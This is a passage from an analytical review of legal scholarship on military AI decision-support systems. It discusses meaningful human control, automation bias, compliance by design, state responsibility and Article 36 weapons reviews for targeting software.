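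The two sides are partly discussing different things. Trabucco and Heller discuss only distinction, and they have autonomous weapons in mind. In her article, Woodcock explains at length why proportionality needs human judgement. That answers Heller's complaint about proportionality, but it answers him less fully on distinction, such as telling a pickup from a tank. Her point about interaction is persuasive for a decision-support system, where the sensible comparison is between a staff with the software and the same staff without it.

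The reply does not address the case where staff using the software reason less well but kill fewer civilians. On Woodcock's reading of IHL, their assessment might fall short, but the civilians who survived as a result would have little reason to object. Shany avoids this problem by granting that machines might follow the rules better and arguing from mercy instead. Woodcock has to hold either that poor reasoning will lead to more deaths in the end, which is a prediction, or that good reasoning matters even when it saves nobody, which she does not argue directly.

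The prediction is untested. Woodcock's article is a legal and conceptual argument, and she did not measure how commanders behave with or without a DSS. The closest evidence comes from other settings and is mixed. Experiments in aviation have found automation bias, and Dorsey cites a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support. But in an experiment on military intelligence analysis, people under time pressure produced better assessments with an AI tool for searching and summarising text than a control group did without it.

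### Counting the dead in advance

Dorsey adds historical examples to Woodcock's point about quantification. During the Vietnam War, the United States measured its progress with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which scored villages on factors such as enemy presence and government control. The scores were unreliable because the data were subjective and manipulated. Later, the American military adopted "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval. The military intended these values to send difficult decisions up the chain of command, not to define what was lawful.

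Dorsey thinks the cut-off values affected legal judgement anyway, through anchoring, the tendency of later estimates to stay close to the first number people see. If the cut-off is ten, a strike that will probably kill nine people can feel acceptable before anyone has asked whether a different weapon or hour would spare them. Dorsey therefore insists that commanders must first take every feasible precaution, and treats proportionality as a last safeguard against the harm that remains. The Pentagon had dropped the cut-off values from its doctrine by 2018, but she expects a DSS to revive the same habit at greater speed. Her history supports Woodcock's concern but makes AI look less like the cause, since an army that gave up the software might still rely on numbers in the same way.

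Dorsey wants fixed points in the targeting process at which people must stop and deliberate, training based on past cases instead of numerical thresholds, and a routine comparison of the harm staff predicted with the harm that occurred. Amoroso and colleagues propose interfaces that slow users down when the stakes are high, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training that teaches scepticism as well as procedure. Most of these measures take time, which many armed forces hope to save by buying the software. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer to put them in a binding treaty, but given current relations between the major powers, they suggest military manuals as the second-best option.

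## Building legal compliance in before a system is used

In *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, Boutin and Woodcock propose to make MHC workable by "putting greater emphasis on pre-deployment stages". For example, an interface that slows its users down, as Amoroso and colleagues recommend, has to exist before the first targeting decision. Someone must ask for it in the contract, a designer must decide when it should intervene, and a tester must find out whether officers simply click through it.

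In her 2023 article on state responsibility, Boutin explains more fully why control at the moment of use is not enough. An air defence system in automatic mode may have an abort button, but the operator has very little time to press it and knows little about what is happening outside. Boutin considers such an override meaningless. By the time the system is in use, other people have decided what it responds to, what it displays and how long it waits, and the operator cannot change those decisions.

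Compliance by design means that states build their legal obligations into a system from the outset and throughout its development, training and testing. Boutin adapts the idea from "ethics by design", in which engineers treat values such as privacy as design requirements, but she applies it to binding law. The software can help a person apply the law instead of applying it itself, for example with a map layer that shows hospitals or a screen that gives the age of the footage. Boutin lists risk assessment, testing, auditing, certification and continued monitoring as practical measures. She does not specify what standard a system must meet in these procedures, and she says that lawyers and engineers still have to work out the technical protocols.

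### Whose conduct counts

Under settled law, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A state can act only through people, and the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces, counts as its own. Responsibility does not normally require proof of intent or fault. Boutin takes these rules from the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001.

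Several lawyers think AI changes nothing about attribution, because whatever soldiers do in their official capacity is attributed to the state, with or without software. Boutin doubts this. She argues that attribution requires a human act or omission that helped to cause the breach, and that the conduct of an operator with no real influence over the outcome may not qualify. In that case, she argues, lawyers should look for the relevant conduct elsewhere. She distinguishes four situations.

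| How the system works | Example | Whose conduct Boutin relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has genuine control | Software highlights objects that the operator can also see | The operator |
| The system acts alone once activated | Air defence in automatic mode | Those who decided to deploy it and set its limits |
| The system recommends and a person approves | Software suggests targets from many sensors | The operator or those who adopted the system, depending on the operator's real control |
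| A future AI acts independently of people | None exists in her account | Possibly the AI itself, as an agent of the state |

Boutin mentions the last possibility mainly to warn against it, since it would treat software as an agent in its own right. The third row covers the DSS, and her argument there is open to question. A member of the armed forces still acts by pressing "approve", so the ordinary rule seems to cover the strike without any need to consider the ministry that bought the software. Boutin herself concludes that there is no "responsibility gap" for states.

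Her account is more useful for finding the breach. If a system leaves an officer only 20 seconds to check a target and the officer does everything feasible in that time, the people who introduced the system may have violated the duty to verify, even though the officer may not have.

### Responsibility before anyone is harmed

A state can break international law without injuring anyone, because responsibility requires a breach, not damage. Developing or buying software is also state conduct when state bodies do it. Both points are settled, but it is harder to say which rule a state could break in a laboratory, since writing code does not violate the ban on attacking civilians.

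Boutin bases her argument on duties that require states to take active steps. Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions obliges them to "respect and ensure respect" for the conventions. Human rights treaties require them to secure people's rights, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires weapons reviews. In its commentary, the ICRC already interprets common Article 1 as a duty to prevent violations, for instance by training soldiers. Boutin extends this to the training of algorithms. She argues that the duties together oblige states to practise compliance by design, which is her own proposal and is not explicitly stated in any treaty.

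If Boutin and Woodcock are right, a state that finds a system cannot comply with a rule must stop developing it or redesign it with enough human involvement to ensure compliance, and doing neither would be a failure of diligence. A state that buys software must ask the seller how it works and test it, and cannot use trade secrets or "wilful blindness" to excuse not knowing. The remedy also suits this early stage, since the state responsible for a breach has to end it and may have to guarantee that it won't recur. But other states would first have to learn of the breach, and armed forces rarely publish the test results of their targeting software.

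States can also incur responsibility through their partners. Boutin gives the example of a state sending an ally AI-generated targets for further checking. If the state learns from repeated mistakes that the ally attacks without checking, it may be responsible for continuing to help. States must also regulate private developers within their jurisdiction, including companies whose products originally had no military purpose.

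### One tool from requirements to review

Researchers outside law have reached a similar position. In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) argue that armed forces have to build in human agency from before development until the review after use, and that it cannot depend only on the last part of the targeting process. The AutoPractices Project, which Ingvild Bode leads at the University of Southern Denmark, turns this argument into a toolkit in *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026). The toolkit contains 54 sets of practices, which 49 specialists helped to compile.

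The toolkit complements Boutin's article, which sets out duties but few procedures. The toolkit contains many procedures, with a warning not to confuse them with legal obligations. It also gives more attention to what happens after deployment than the chapter's emphasis on earlier stages would suggest. Together, the toolkit and the article give a fair idea of what compliance by design could mean for the DSS that scans drone footage and marks trucks as probable rocket launchers.

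Officials at the defence ministry first decide what the software is for. Suppose they want it to find launchers in open desert, and rule out using it in towns or to mark people. These limits matter to the duty to ensure respect for IHL because they determine which mistakes the tool can make. If officials leave the purpose vague, the seller will decide it for them. The AutoPractices Project warns that senior commanders may think they have more agency than earlier decisions have left them.

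Annotators then label thousands of images, some of which show a tarpaulin-covered lorry that could be carrying rockets or water pipes. Whether they may answer "can't tell" matters legally, because an officer who must verify a target needs to know where there is doubt. Software trained on forced guesses may give a high score to a lorry that a person found ambiguous. Under the toolkit, armies should record who selects, labels and evaluates the data, and where the data have gaps, since a model trained mainly on footage from one region may fail in another.

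A designer can mark a truck on the screen with only a red box, or can also show the score, the age of the footage and the data behind the match. The toolkit favours showing what led to the match and offering more than one course of action, though it acknowledges that too much information will overwhelm people. An officer who sees only a red box has little to help her verify the target, which Article 57 requires her to do, and automation bias makes her likely to accept the match.

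Test results depend on the conditions testers choose. Software that scores well on clear footage of parked launchers may still misidentify civilian lorries moving through dust. According to the toolkit, testers should also check whether the intended users get the information they need to decide lawfully, and should rely on independent audits rather than the seller's claims. An army that doesn't test a system it buys may discover a fault only after a strike, and Boutin considers such testing a legal duty.

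Before a military adopts the tool, its lawyers have to decide whether Article 36 requires a weapons review and, if so, which uses they can approve. They might approve it for use in open desert only if a second source confirms each match. Without a review, perhaps nobody will ever compare the tool's known errors with the rules on attacks.

The commander turns those conditions into orders that specify where staff may use the tool, who checks a match and how long the check should take. Options in the toolkit include having several operators review a target or deliberately slowing the pace. The rules on precautions and proportionality apply directly here. A commander who moves the tool to a farming district because it did well in the desert abandons the assumptions behind every earlier approval.

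Some months later, analysts can compare the marked trucks with what patrols found. The toolkit recommends records like those of an aircraft's flight recorder, new tests after each update, and a panel of specialists to help decide whether to keep, pause or retire the system. These measures bear on the duty to prevent violations, because a state that knows about a recurring error can hardly call the next one unforeseeable. If nobody checks the matches, mistaken ones may enter the next set of training data as confirmed launchers.

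The toolkit refers readers to Woodcock's chapter with Klonowska and to Kwik's chapter on repeated assessment. Both are in *Legal, Ethical, and Technical Dilemmas in Military Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 DILEMA book that Boutin, Woodcock and Soltanzadeh edited. Klonowska and Kwik were also among the specialists who took part in the toolkit. Wood's article lists Boutin and Woodcock's chapter on MHC in a footnote, among works on the legal aspects of developing and deploying such systems.

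### Weapons review for software that is not a weapon

Article 36 applies to a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A government could claim that software that marks trucks needs no review because it doesn't fire anything, but Boutin writes that such systems can "arguably" qualify as means or methods of warfare. She cites an article by Klonowska on the review of decision-support systems under Article 36.

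The purpose of the rule supports her. If officers attack what the software recommends, an error in it can kill people just as an error in a missile's guidance can. But armies also use maps, radios and weather forecasts in attacks, and few lawyers would want to review them all. A workable test might be whether the software helps to select what to attack. The truck tool would then need a review and a payroll program would not, although software that only sorts surveillance footage would remain a hard case. Boutin's broader argument would hold even under a narrow reading of Article 36, because common Article 1 would still apply. But states would lose a practical benefit, since Article 36 gives lawyers a definite question to answer before adoption.

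In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, an analysis for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) describe how a legal review can become outdated. Project Maven, an American program, began as a tool for analysing video, but its operators later experimented with it and came to use it for targeting. A review of the video analysis would not have covered targeting. Machine-learning models can also change after deployment. For these reasons, Assaad and Dorsey think armed forces may need continuous or repeated reviews.

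They also argue that Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel has reportedly used to generate targets in Gaza, could in principle have passed a formal Article 36 review. Assaad and Dorsey think the problem lay mainly in how the army used the systems, and in the speed and scale of targeting they made possible. Reviewing every decision-support system would therefore achieve little if lawyers looked only at the software. They would also have to ask how many targets a day it will produce and how many people will check them.

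### Law that resists coding

Some legal rules are easy to build in. For example, an engineer can give a system a list of hospitals and block any recommendation to strike them. Open-ended standards are harder to build in, and Boutin concedes that proportionality and distinction "may not be reducible to code". Assaad and Dorsey say that developers rarely build in safeguards for proportionality and that doing so is arguably impossible.

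In 2022 Woodcock co-wrote a paper on modelling proportionality computationally, and the following year she argued that a machine's verdict on proportionality is unfit for commanders to rely on. The two positions are compatible if the model is used to clarify the assessment. To model a judgement, researchers have to break it into steps and list the facts each step needs, and a commander could use that list without receiving a verdict.

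Also in 2022, Kwik and Zurek, two other members of the DILEMA project, went further. With Tom van Engers, they proposed a hypothetical targeting system designed around IHL, while acknowledging that many people doubt AI can be designed to comply with the law. The Asser Institute describes their design as a hybrid of data-driven and knowledge-driven methods, with a model of the necessary legal tests and variables. In such a system, a learned component might estimate how many people are in a building, while written rules determine which legal test the estimate is used in.

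This would answer part of Woodcock's objection, because written rules, unlike statistical patterns, identify the facts that matter. It would not answer her point about valuing life. A programmer could set an exchange rate between civilian deaths and military advantage that anyone could inspect, but the programmer would have made the proportionality judgement in advance, for attacks nobody had yet foreseen.

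For open standards, compliance by design works best when it equips people to judge. Boutin's instruction to redesign a system until it has "sufficient human involvement" suggests this approach. But it also brings back some of the vagueness that she and Woodcock wanted to remove from MHC, because someone still has to decide how much involvement is sufficient.

### Limits fixed in advance

A design can also fail because the war changes. But Wood gives the most detailed argument that early decisions can still amount to control. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from building sites, send it out at night when work is unlikely, restrict its range and make it switch itself off after an hour. They can also require several sensors to agree before it fires. Each measure reduces the risk of hitting the wrong target without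 requiring a person to watch the weapon.

Wood compares this with a grenade, which cannot distinguish between people, so the soldier has to consider who might be in the building before throwing it. If a civilian dies, the soldier may have made a mistake but did not lose control of the grenade. For Wood, people control a weapon when it extends their will, which requires them to understand it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. He excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

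This is good support for setting limits early, but Wood's idea of control is less demanding than the one Boutin and Woodcock need. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is exercising it criminally. If the purpose of MHC is to help people comply with the law, that kind of control is not enough. His examples also depend on narrow limits. An hour's flight over an empty field leaves little time for the facts to change, but if a weapon circles for two days, the assessment on which its launch depended may go out of date.

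Wood is much less optimistic about a DSS. He fears that people who receive a recommendation before forming a view will "offload" their will onto the machine, even though they still make the final decision. He thinks better design and training can reduce the danger, but limiting where staff may use the truck tool does not make an officer think about the truck.

Control applied before a system is used therefore has to continue during use. According to the toolkit, a system may go through "tiny AI lifecycles" in the field as it collects new data and engineers retrain it. Bode (2026) told a United Nations exchange in June that the use of a system cannot be treated in isolation from the earlier stages, and called for documentation and feedback to connect them. An officer who notices that the truck tool keeps marking harvesters needs a way to reach someone who can restrict or withdraw it, preferably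 the same day.

### Testing under pressure

All this takes time, and armed forces often buy AI to save time. Assaad and Dorsey report that developers and militaries have frequently sidelined testing or deliberately cut it short to field systems faster. They partly blame the habits of the commercial technology sector, where a company can release an imperfect product and correct it with an update. Updating a military system does not reverse the harm from an earlier strike. Some people in the field argue that traditional testing no longer suits such complex systems. Assaad and Dorsey agree that it needs changes but see no reason to abandon it, since armies still use it for conventional weapons.

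Boutin and Woodcock propose that governments demand proof of compliance before they buy a system, and reject any system that cannot support lawful use. This timing makes sense because the buyer still has leverage. A ministry that discovers a legal problem on delivery may have to choose between an expensive redesign and fielding the system as it is. During a war, though, a ministry may fear a delay more than a bad test result, and it will fear delay even more if a rival's programme is moving faster.

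Lawyers inside the ministry can cite Boutin's argument, since on her reading inadequate testing can itself be a breach. But a standard of diligence leaves room to argue about how much testing was enough, particularly if the enemy was advancing at the time. She raises the possibility of strict liability, under which a state would answer for harm even if it had been careful, as some rules on hazardous activities already provide. That would remove the argument about diligence and expose states that test poorly to greater liability. It would also require new rules, which the states now buying these systems would have to accept.
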